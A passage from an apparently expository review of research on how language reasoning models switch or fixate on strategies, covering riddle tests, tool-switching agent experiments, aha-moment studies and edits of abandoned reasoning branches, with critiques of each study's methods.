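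Changing how often a model switches tests whether switching causes failure more directly than observing the model's normal behaviour. TIP does this on the same problems with the same model, so its gains are evidence that some switches do harm. The gains are small compared with the fivefold difference in switching frequency between correct and incorrect answers, which suggests that most of that difference doesn't cause failure. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised eight words and phrases, including "wait", "alternatively" and "but", and accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed at any difficulty level. Such words also introduce checks and corrections, so penalising them may prevent useful switches as well as harmful ones.

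### What a forced continuation can establish

If a model is forced to continue a thought it abandoned and reaches the right answer, the thought was a workable start that the same model could complete. This is better evidence than a judge's opinion, and the difficulty of the problem can't account for it. However, it doesn't show that switching was a mistake, because the switch may also have led to the right answer. SteadyThought rejects the original continuation without requiring that it ended in a wrong answer.

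The test conditions also differ from the original situation. SteadyThought removes all earlier thoughts, including failed attempts that might have interfered with the model's reasoning and partial results it might have needed. Its list of blocked words includes "check" and "verify", which gives the model less chance to correct itself. A failed continuation is therefore weak evidence against the strategy. Another model reviewed a sample of the thoughts that SteadyThought had discarded after failed continuations and classified about 8% of them as potentially workable.

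*Retro-Search* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) had already come closer to a real comparison between switching and continuing. It kept the full trace up to the switch, blocked switch words only in the next step, and then let the model continue freely. Each path that reached the right answer received a value of 0.9 raised to the number of steps it took, so shorter paths were worth more. The original path, including the switch, was kept unless the new one had a higher value.

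Retro-Search revises only traces that already ended in the right answer, so it can identify wasteful switches but not switches that caused a failure. It also compares the better of two new continuations with a single recorded path. Even if continuing and switching were equally good and always led to the right answer, the better continuation would be shorter than the recorded path about two times out of three. Training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on its own revised traces shortened its answers by 21% to 31%. Accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.5% to 69.5% when the model always chose the most probable token, but fell from 71.0% to 70.6% under ordinary sampling.

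Researchers would have to sample both continuing and switching repeatedly from the same point to tell whether a switch was premature. Suppose continuing succeeds 40% of the time and switching 70%. A single forced continuation would still have a 40% chance of succeeding, and if it did, SteadyThought would train the model to prefer continuing, the worse choice.

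## Keeping a strategy that does not fit

The opposite mistake to underthinking is fixation, which means keeping a strategy that doesn't fit the problem although a better one is available. The classic evidence comes from people. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published an experiment in which people had to measure out water using three jars, A, B and C. In one practice problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

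127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100

After five practice problems with this solution, people had to measure 18 units with jars of 15, 39 and 3. The practised method still works, because 39 − 15 − 2 × 3 = 18, but it is simpler to fill the two smaller jars, because 15 + 3 = 18. Most people who had done the practice used the long method, while almost everyone in a control group without the practice used the short one.

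The series also contained a problem that the practised method couldn't solve. In a version with schoolchildren, 58% failed it under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters told the children that the test was timed and would affect their grades, 97% failed.

These are different kinds of failure. On the 18-unit problem, the old method worked but took more pouring than necessary, and nothing about it looked wrong. On the other problem, the old method gave the wrong amount, and many people still didn't find another.

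A language model can keep an unsuitable strategy for at least three reasons. The problem may look like a familiar type but need a different method. The strategy may be failing without any visible sign. Or there may be a clear sign, such as an error message, that the model doesn't act on. The reason matters because a clearer error message might help in the third case but not in the first two.

### Problems that look like other problems

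In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. If the cowboy rides out on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain its test, although in the version tested the cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal reading was enough to answer it. Nine models each answered all 60 items ten times, and 100 people each answered six.

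The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at about 68% for the models and 66% for people, so a single score would have hidden the difference. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the altered riddles they got wrong.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each original riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The table shows, in percent, how often the models came close and their accuracy.

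| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
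| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

The better a model could recall a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But a model that has memorised a riddle can still avoid this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but mostly adapted to the altered versions. It looked for a trick in an estimated 3% of its answers to altered riddles, compared with 78% for Opus.

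The models answered without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore measures which strategy a model picks immediately, but not whether it would drop that strategy after a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

The comparison with people is also less direct than it looks, because many of the models knew the original riddles, while the researchers excluded any answer from a person who already knew the riddle. The models were therefore closer to Luchins's practised group, and the people to his control group. People who had just learned the 30 originals might have made more of the mistakes that the models made.

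One could also defend the models' guess, since someone who asks how an ordinary event is possible probably has a trick in mind or has misquoted a riddle. Fascendini and colleagues accept that the guess may be statistically reasonable, but answer that a model which makes it still hasn't checked whether the problem needs a trick. People usually took the same odd questions literally, which partly supports their answer.

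### Going over the same ground

Extended reasoning gives a model a chance to notice a poor fit before it answers. How much this helps depends on how the model uses that reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 uses much of it to re-examine ideas it has already considered. In a simple example from Marjanović and colleagues, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, so it takes 3 bolts in total. R1 found this answer straight away, then rechecked three times whether "half that much" could mean something else, and concluded each time that it couldn't.

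In the annotated mathematics traces, R1's first attempt was usually its longest. Later cycles tended to get shorter, with a longer one roughly every five cycles. In these longer cycles, R1 typically worked through a new approach, as it did in the round-table seating trace.

To measure repetition, Marjanović and colleagues counted how many five-word sequences in a trace had occurred before. They also calculated how varied its vocabulary was:

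diversity = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here p(w) is the share of the trace made up of the word w, and N is the total number of words. By both measures, R1 repeated itself more on harder mathematics problems. There was also some evidence that wrong answers contained more repetition than right ones.

These measures are only a rough guide to fixation, because longer texts tend to repeat themselves anyway. Eight different words have a diversity of 1. If the same eight words appear twice, the figure falls to 0.75, even though the second pass might be a useful check. R1 writes more on hard problems and in wrong answers, so length could account for some of the increase. A trace can also stick to one bad plan while repeating very little, for instance by working through one new case after another.

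Returning to an old idea isn't always a mistake, either. In the seating problem, R1 would have done well to stay with its first approach. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why R1's longest traces so often end in wrong answers. The model may follow a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it and settle on another. They illustrate each with a trace but don't report how common each one is. Only the first is a case of fixation, since in the second the model abandons an answer it should have kept.

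Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a more direct sign of fixation in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Because the puzzles have exact rules, software could check the solutions a model proposed partway through its trace. When a model failed, it had often settled on a wrong answer early and spent its remaining tokens stuck on it.

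The paper became better known for its claim that accuracy collapses on larger puzzles, which critics attacked. In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that the full answers to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models' output limits. Those objections undermine the evidence for a collapse, but they don't explain why a model would keep an early wrong answer to a solvable puzzle when it had tokens left. They do mean that some of the failed traces in the study may not be cases of fixation.

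### When a failing strategy leaves no sign

If people change strategy more readily than models, their reasoning traces might show what models are missing. In November 2025 the technology news site The Decoder reported that people switch flexibly between strategies, while models tend to produce long, linear chains. In one example, a person solved a checkerboard puzzle with a short argument about the colours of the squares. DeepSeek-R1 listed coordinates one by one and moved back and forth between hypotheses for more than 7,000 tokens before reaching a similar abstraction.

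The article described the first version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), which compared about 171,000 model traces with only 54 human traces. A later version has 1,346 human traces, from people who talked aloud while solving 30 everyday problems. Fifteen open models, including Qwen3, Olmo 3 and several small models distilled from R1, each solved the same problems once.

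Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score every trace for 28 elements of reasoning, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present. They then adjusted the scores for length. People averaged 0.66 for choosing a strategy and models averaged 0.84, the opposite of what one would expect from the news report. The table gives the scores for this element and three related ones, grouped by whether the answer was right.

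| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a strategy | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Checking a step or result | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

None of these scores measures how often the strategy changes. A trace can score 2 for choosing a strategy even if the strategy is picked at the start and never reconsidered. People also leave familiar steps unsaid when they talk, which lowers their scores on most elements. So the newer figures don't prove that models switch more often than people, but they remove much of the support for the claim that models switch less.

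The row on overall progress is more relevant to fixation, because Li and colleagues define this element as judging whether the reasoning is on track and whether to persist or change strategy. Models did this less than half as much in wrong answers as in right ones, while the difference for people was much smaller. This could mean that models fail because they stop monitoring their progress, but the type of problem might also explain the gap. Models monitored themselves much less on open-ended problems, such as analysing a case with no single correct solution, than on ordinary word problems. If they also made more mistakes on open-ended problems, the gap would appear even if monitoring had no effect.

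Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to check their work from training on problems with verifiable answers, and therefore check less when they can't recompute the answer. People, by contrast, checked their work about equally on all types of problem, and talked more about their goals and their own limitations when the problem was open-ended.

Failure was also harder to see in the models' traces than in people's reasoning. People's average coherence score was 1.02 in wrong answers and 1.81 in right ones, while for models the difference was only 0.18. Rereading its own trace may therefore do little to prompt a model to change strategy.

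Agreement between several attempts may seem a better sign that a strategy is sound. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied this using an agent that answers questions by searching for documents. The agent works in steps, each with a thought, an action such as a search, and the result. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA and recorded its hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next token. For each question they then calculated

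similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs

where hᵢ is the hidden state of run i at the end of a given step. The cosine is 1 if two states point in exactly the same direction, and ten runs give 45 pairs. To measure how much the agent's behaviour varied, they divided the standard deviation of the number of steps per run by the average number.

When the runs on a question had more similar hidden states at the fourth step, they varied less, with a correlation of −0.35. Mehta and Datta found the same tendency in Qwen 2.5 72B and Phi-3 Medium. A simple explanation is that runs that find the same documents have similar text in their context, so they are likely to have similar hidden states and to continue in similar ways. The correlation need not mean that the agent had settled on a course by the fourth step. The overlap in the documents retrieved predicted the runs' variability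 better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta took this overlap into account, the link with the hidden states almost disappeared.

The link was also absent on hard questions, where the correlation was −0.02, compared with −0.57 on easy ones. This limits its value as a warning, since an agent is most likely to need one on hard questions.

Similar hidden states didn't mean the agent was right. On 62 questions Llama was nearly always right, and on 21 it was nearly always wrong but usually gave the same answer. Average similarity was 0.90 for the questions it got right and 0.93 for those it consistently got wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten runs can agree because the strategy is sound or because the same misleading document came up in every search.

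Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent to commit to a strategy after a few steps. Its behaviour varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy didn't improve. Compared with no added instruction, the reduction was only 15% and may have been due to chance. They had more success with a simple monitor that used the hidden states from three unfinished runs to distinguish stable questions from variable ones about 81% of the time. This might help people decide which questions are worth extra runs or human review.

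Mehta and Datta compared separate runs and acknowledge that they never observed an agent keep its strategy after receiving contrary evidence, so their results aren't direct evidence of premature commitment, despite the paper's title. They also tested only older models. To observe an agent keeping a failed strategy, researchers have to make the strategy fail while the agent is using it.

### When an agent ignores the signs

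*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) does this with tools that stop working. The test borrows its design from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out a rule for sorting cards and the rule later changes without warning.

In the main version, an agent schedules meetings. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free time, called A, B and C here. The tools all take the same inputs and differ visibly only in their names and descriptions, but only one group works at any given time. Tools from the other groups return a bare failure message. A full session lasts 90 turns, with one new request per turn, and follows this schedule:

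| Turns | Group that works |
|---|---|
| 1–15 | A |
| 16–40 | B |
| 41–65 | A, B or C |
| 66–90 | A, B or C |

At turn 41, the software copies the session and continues it in three versions, one for each group. The version that stays with B ends after turn 65. At turn 66, the software splits each of the other two into three again. This gives nine end points, three after turn 65 and six after turn 90. The versions in which the working group stays the same serve as controls, so Ye can compare agents with identical pasts that differ only in whether the tools have just changed.

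The accuracy measure covers the periods after each scheduled change point. Let sₖ be the share of the agent's calls to these tools in period k that go to the working group. Then

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that always calls only the working group scores 1. An agent that calls the working group and one other group on every turn has a share of 0.5 in each period, so its score after three periods is 0.5³ = 0.125, even though it found a working tool every time. Ye therefore also reports how many requests the agent completed. To complete a request, the agent must call the working group at least once, call the necessary supporting tools, and take no forbidden actions.

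In one pattern, which Ye calls concentration, an agent settles on one group and keeps calling it after it stops working. In the other, retention, the agent calls the working group but also calls other groups. GPT-5.5 showed retention. After group C started working for the first time at turn 41, the model called all three groups on about half the turns and completed 87% of requests.

| Model | Requests completed after the first change to C (%) | Φ, normal prompt | Φ, prompt to switch after failure |
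|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5's low score has little to do with fixation. It scored 0.28 when B kept working after turn 40 and 0.27 when the working group changed back to A. The same change lowered DeepSeek's score from 0.82 to 0.41. Calling several groups takes more calls, but it is a sensible precaution if tools can fail without notice. Six runs with Claude Opus 4.8 showed a similar pattern when C was new. The model completed 99% of those requests, although only about a third of its calls went to C.

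The tools' descriptions also affect how many groups a model calls. In two other settings, Ye presented the groups as parts of one service or as competing providers. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when they seemed to complement each other, and about one per turn when they seemed to compete. Its habit of calling several groups therefore depends partly on the tools' apparent purpose.

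DeepSeek and Gemini provide better evidence of fixation. In 12 of DeepSeek's 16 sessions and 10 of Gemini's, the agent had settled on B by turn 40. When these agents failed to call C after it became the working group, DeepSeek went back to B every time and Gemini did so 93% of the time. MiMo had settled on B in only two sessions, so its main difficulty was forming a habit.

One of DeepSeek's sessions is an example of ignoring a failure. The agent used group A from the start and kept using it after B became the working group. At turn 41, when C became the working group, a user asked for a meeting on Tuesday morning. The agent tried two tools from A, both failed, and it noted that everything had failed. It then took an afternoon time from a tool for comparing time zones and drafted an email proposing it. It never tried another group, and it did much the same for the next 24 requests.

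MiMo tried harder in a similar session but made no further progress. It went from three calls per turn to eight, all to groups A and B, and finally drafted an email asking for other days because no time seemed to be available. More effort within the same strategy can look like persistence in a difficult task, but here a single call to group C would have solved the problem.

### Telling the causes apart

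The agents in these sessions received a failure message every time, but the message was bare, and they may have read it as a passing fault or a sign that no time was free. To test this, Ye replaced it with one saying the tool was temporarily unavailable. On a path from A to B to C and back to A, GPT-5.5's score hardly changed, from 0.06 to 0.05. DeepSeek scored 0.36 with one message and 0.34 with the other. Each model had only four or five runs with the new message, and a temporary fault is arguably a reason to try the same tool again later. Still, an unclear message doesn't seem to be the main problem.

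The prompt in the table's last column had a much larger effect. It told the agent to keep using the tool that had just succeeded, to switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and not to mix groups in one turn. With this prompt, DeepSeek tried B, A and C in a single turn after the change to C and then used only C. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek had previously missed the working group on 18% and 36% of the turns when C was new, but with this prompt they never did. Both models could evidently recognise a failure and act on it, but didn't always do so unless the prompt told them to. Similarly, after Luchins warned people "Don't be blind", more than half used the simplest method on the remaining problems.

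GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 still exaggerates how much better it became at adapting. The instruction not to mix groups raises the score directly, because mixing was the main reason the score was low. The prompt also states the best policy for this test, where a single failure proves that the whole group has stopped working. If tools sometimes failed at random, the same rule would make an agent abandon working tools.

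The prompt barely helped MiMo or Gemini. MiMo missed the working group more often when C was new, on 44% of turns compared with 34% before. Ye suggests that such models may need further training or external control. The main test included only four models, too few to tell whether general ability or something else about these two explains the difference.

A clearer failure message wouldn't help with the riddles, because the model answers at once and receives no feedback. A test would have to let the same models reason at length, or present the same facts in a form that doesn't resemble a riddle. If accuracy rose in the plain version, the resemblance to a riddle would be the cause of the errors. If it rose only with longer reasoning, that would show the models can drop a first reading when they have the chance to examine it.

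A mathematics problem solved without tools is probably the hardest case, because the only warning may be as faint as the awkward expressions in the earlier algebra problem. If an agent carries on after an explicit failure message, messy algebra seems unlikely to make it change course.

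## Whether switching improves the answer, and what failed attempts leave behind

When a model does change course, its answer may not get any better. Much of the early optimism on this point came from a single trace. In January 2025 DeepSeek published an excerpt in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero was looking for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x, with a > 1

The model squared both sides twice and got a fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation.

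DeepSeek saw this as evidence that a reward for right answers was enough for a model to develop advanced problem-solving strategies on its own. It originally called the moment a "captivating example" of what reinforcement learning can lead to, a passage reproduced in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the moment as a sudden increase in use of the word "wait", and still treats it as a distinct change in how the model reasons.

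The excerpt itself shows less than that. After the interruption, the model squares both sides of the same equation again, which is backtracking rather than a change of strategy. The excerpt also ends before the answer, so readers can't tell whether going back helped.

Reinforcement learning may not have created the behaviour either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek later trained into R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication in which the model learned complex self-correction but never expressed an aha moment in words.

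### A million traces

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such moments help. They trained small models with the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had used. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle about getting a car out of a crowded grid. Every 50 training steps, they saved a copy of the model and sampled eight answers to each test problem at each of four levels of randomness. Including runs of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, this produced over a million traces.

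A trace counted as containing a shift if it included an explicit cue, such as "wait", "instead" or "contradiction", and GPT-4o judged that the model then materially revised its earlier idea. The revision could be a new method, a new candidate answer or the correction of an earlier hypothesis, so not every shift is a switch of strategy. The definition also leaves out changes of method made without a cue word. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, though the annotators agreed with one another only about 70% of the time.

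Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. The three tasks contribute very differently to these two figures, so the gap is weaker evidence that shifts do harm than it appears.

| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift (%) | Right with a shift (%) | Right without a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
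| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Sliding-block puzzle | 320,000 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model almost never solved the sliding-block puzzle, whether or not it changed course. This puzzle supplied 83% of the traces with a shift (about 45,800 of 55,300), but only 41% of the traces without one. Even if shifts had made no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks, pooled accuracy would have been about 5.1% with a shift and 16.2% without. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for roughly 11 of the 14 points in the gap.

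On the crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate, but after controls for the clue and the level of randomness, the difference was only about three points and may have been due to chance. The crossword prompt also affects this result, because it included an instruction to reconsider if a check failed and a demonstration using a clue from the test, "Shoe liner at home on fish" (INSOLE). In one trace that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reproduce, the model repeats the demonstration almost word for word, including the wrong path and the recovery. Only about 200 crossword traces with a shift were correct, and 640 traces were attempts at this clue, so copying could account for a good part of the apparent benefit.

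The mathematics results are more informative. The last column of the next table compares traces for the same problem and adjusts for the level of randomness.

| Model | Traces with a shift (%) | Right with a shift (%) | Right without a shift (%) | Adjusted difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 28.2 | 66.1 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 28.2 | 45.7 | −5.3 |

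For all three models, the adjusted difference is much smaller than the raw one, as one would expect if models change course more often on hard problems. The remaining difference doesn't show that the shifts did harm, because a bad start can lead to both a shift and a wrong answer. Traces with a shift might have been even less accurate if the model had not shifted.

The prompt also limited mathematics answers to 750 tokens, which leaves little room to try a second method after the first fails. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536. It trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, while d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained for at most 1,000. They found that shifts became neither more common nor more helpful during training, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, so there was little improvement that shifts could have caused.

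They also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself. It solved about 54% of the mathematics problems when its reasoning contained no shift and 20% when it contained one. Both figures are far below R1's usual accuracy on this test, which suggests that the short limit or the strict answer format lowered its scores. It is also unclear how often R1 shifted, because the paper's text gives at most 0.25% and its tables give about 5%. Other studies find changes of course in R1's traces far more often.

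### A stricter definition of insight

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reserve the term "aha moment" for something rarer than a shift. For a given problem and checkpoint k, they require three things:

accuracy < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint

share of traces with a shift < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint

P(right | shift) − P(right) > δ₃ at checkpoint k

A combination of problem and checkpoint qualifies if the model used to fail on the problem and seldom changed course on it, and the traces in which it now changes course are more accurate than its traces overall. With the selected thresholds, at most 0.57% of combinations in mathematics qualified.

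Even these cases are weak evidence of insight. The model made only eight attempts per combination, so a single lucky attempt could meet the third condition. In all five of the paper's mathematical examples, exactly one of the eight attempts contained a shift, and it was the only correct one. In one example, the model calculated an angle of −40°, wrote that an angle should be positive, and answered 40.

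### Prompting the model to reconsider

Spontaneous shifts are hard to interpret because the model makes them when something may already have gone wrong. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro therefore also triggered reconsideration themselves by querying the model again after each answer with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right answers wrong.

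These counts give the repair and damage rates.

| Model | First pass (%) | Second pass (%) | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 40.6 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 37.1 |

The smallest model was about as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy still rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, reconsideration would lower the accuracy of any model that got more than about half its first answers right. Qwen2.5-7B was better at changing wrong answers while keeping right ones, but Llama was worse at this and lost four points of accuracy.

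d'Aliberti and Ribeiro recommend triggering reconsideration when the model is uncertain. Among the fifth of mathematics answers with the highest entropy, the smallest model's accuracy rose by 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 among the rest. But the uncertain answers were also less often right to begin with, so there was less to spoil. If the repair and damage rates had been the same in both groups, the gains would have been about 14 and 7 points, close to the actual figures. In a regression that took the first answer's correctness into account, entropy made no clear difference for this model. It did make a large difference in a smaller test of three other cues, so it may still be useful in some conditions.

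d'Aliberti and Ribeiro write that they re-queried the model with the cue appended, but don't state whether the query included the first answer. If it did, the model could examine its earlier work and had another 750 tokens to finish it. If it didn't, the second pass was a new attempt with a different prompt, and the phrase "step by step" may have had more effect than "reconsider".

They didn't try a neutral prompt, which would help to separate these effects. In their other three cues, they told the model that its reasoning might be wrong, that its approach didn't look correct, or that something was not right. As in the experiments on finished answers, a model may change its answer because the prompt implies a mistake. A second pass that only asked the model to solve the problem step by step would show how much of the gain depends on that implication.

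### Voiced doubt and the word "wait"

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, inserted doubt into the trace itself, so it was certainly part of the model's input. They collected wrong traces from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut each one at four points between 20% and 90% of its length, and let the model continue. They added a short expression of doubt before some continuations and nothing before the others, which provided a baseline for how often a new continuation succeeds anyway.

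A doubt cue recovered around 15% of the wrong traces. Without one, recovery fell almost to zero when the model had to continue from the 90% point. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked nearly as well as "Wait, is that correct?" Kim and colleagues conclude that expressing uncertainty is what helps the model, and that "wait" is only one common way to do it. But they used only wrong traces, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the same doubt would turn wrong.

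Reasoning models often try to correct reasoning that is sound. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to find corrections that a model began without any visible error, and to judge whether the reasoning had actually gone wrong. It had in only 24.4% of cases on average across four reasoning models, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for the smallest R1-Distill model tested.

Such false alarms may still be useful, because a trace can go wrong without containing a contradiction that would prompt a correction. How much harm they do depends on what the model does next. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" that come before a jump in the probability of the answer from those that come after it. Before the jump, the word usually extends or redirects the reasoning, so a false alarm could lead the model away from a sound plan. After the jump, it usually introduces a check of a solution the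 model has already reached, so a false alarm may do no more than use extra tokens.

Kim and colleagues also removed expressions of doubt. When they blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in two R1-Distill models, accuracy fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes expressed uncertainty in other ways. They then trained each of five models on 800 of its own correct solutions, which it had been told to write without expressing doubt. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 50.0% to 30.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

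These losses are large even for a test of 30 problems. But a model told to proceed directly may also leave out checks and alternative methods, and training on its solutions would teach the same omissions. The experiment shows that the less direct style of reasoning is useful as a whole, and doubt may be only one part of that style.

The paper also argues mathematically that occasional doubt is enough. Let H be the model's uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy and starting at H₀. Suppose that while H is above some level η, the model expresses doubt with probability at least ρ at each step, that each expression lowers H by at least δ, and that no step ever raises it. Then the expected number of steps needed to bring H down to η is at most

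H₀ / (ρδ)

For example, that is 3,000 steps when H₀ = 3, ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. Kim and colleagues give a smaller limit, with H₀ − η in place of H₀, but their proof overlooks that the last expression of doubt can reduce H below η. Even the corrected result assumes that every doubt is informative, which is the point in dispute. An entropy of zero means only that the model is certain, and it may be certain of a wrong answer.

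### The effect of abandoned branches

When a model changes strategy, its earlier attempt stays in the trace. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied how much of a trace consists of such attempts and how they affect the reasoning that follows. They used ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and versions of Qwen3, and sampled 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions.

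Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning turned off, converted each trace into a graph. Each node is a reasoning step, the links show which step leads to which, and a colour marks steps that belong to an attempt the model gave up. From this Feng and colleagues calculated

failed-step fraction = number of failed steps / number of all steps

If a model abandons 4 of the 16 steps in a trace, the failed-step fraction is 0.25. A step counts as failed if the model abandoned it, whether or not it was correct. A trace that follows one mistaken plan to a wrong answer without abandoning any steps has a failed-step fraction of zero.

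The researchers compared each trace with the average for its own question so that hard questions would not distort the comparison. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right for all ten models on both sets of questions. Trace length and the share spent reviewing earlier work were less consistent predictors. For Claude on the mathematics problems, for instance, more reviewing went with higher accuracy.

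The fraction also helped pick good answers. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each problem on the 2025 AIME and chose the one with the lowest fraction. This raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% compared with a random choice, even though Claude drew the graphs without seeing the correct answers. Any statistic that predicts correctness will improve selection, whatever the reason for the link, so this result isn't evidence that failed steps cause wrong answers, though they present it as such. They also didn't compare their method with a majority vote over the 64 answers, which is simpler and needs no graphs.

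Their editing experiment is a better test of causation. They took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B and located the first and last abandoned branch in each. The model continued from the end of the branch, from the same text with the branch deleted, or from the same text with the branch replaced by a short summary. It wrote eight continuations of each version, with no token limit. The table shows the percentage that reached the right answer.

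| Model | Branch edited | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the abandoned branch raised the success rate by 8 to 14 points, so in these traces the failed attempt made success less likely even after the model had given it up. Summarizing the branch instead preserved most of the gain for R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, a summary of the first branch eliminated nearly all of the gain, so a brief account of a failed idea can apparently be almost as harmful as the full text.

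However, all these traces had ended in a wrong answer, and almost any passage from a failed trace will tend to look harmful. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Midway through, half of its traces are in a good position, with an 80% chance of success, and half are in a bad one, with a 20% chance. Four out of five failed traces were in the bad position, so new continuations from the midpoint of failed traces succeed 32% of the time on average. Deleting everything and starting again raises this to 50%. For successful traces, the same deletion lowers the rate from 68% to 50%.

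Feng and colleagues didn't edit any successful traces, so they can't tell whether abandoned branches are harmful on average. In a successful trace, a dead end may have ruled out a tempting idea or produced a result that the model used later. A fairer test would delete abandoned branches from both successful and unsuccessful traces and, for comparison, delete passages of similar length that the model hadn't abandoned.

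### Why "let me start over" is not a fresh start

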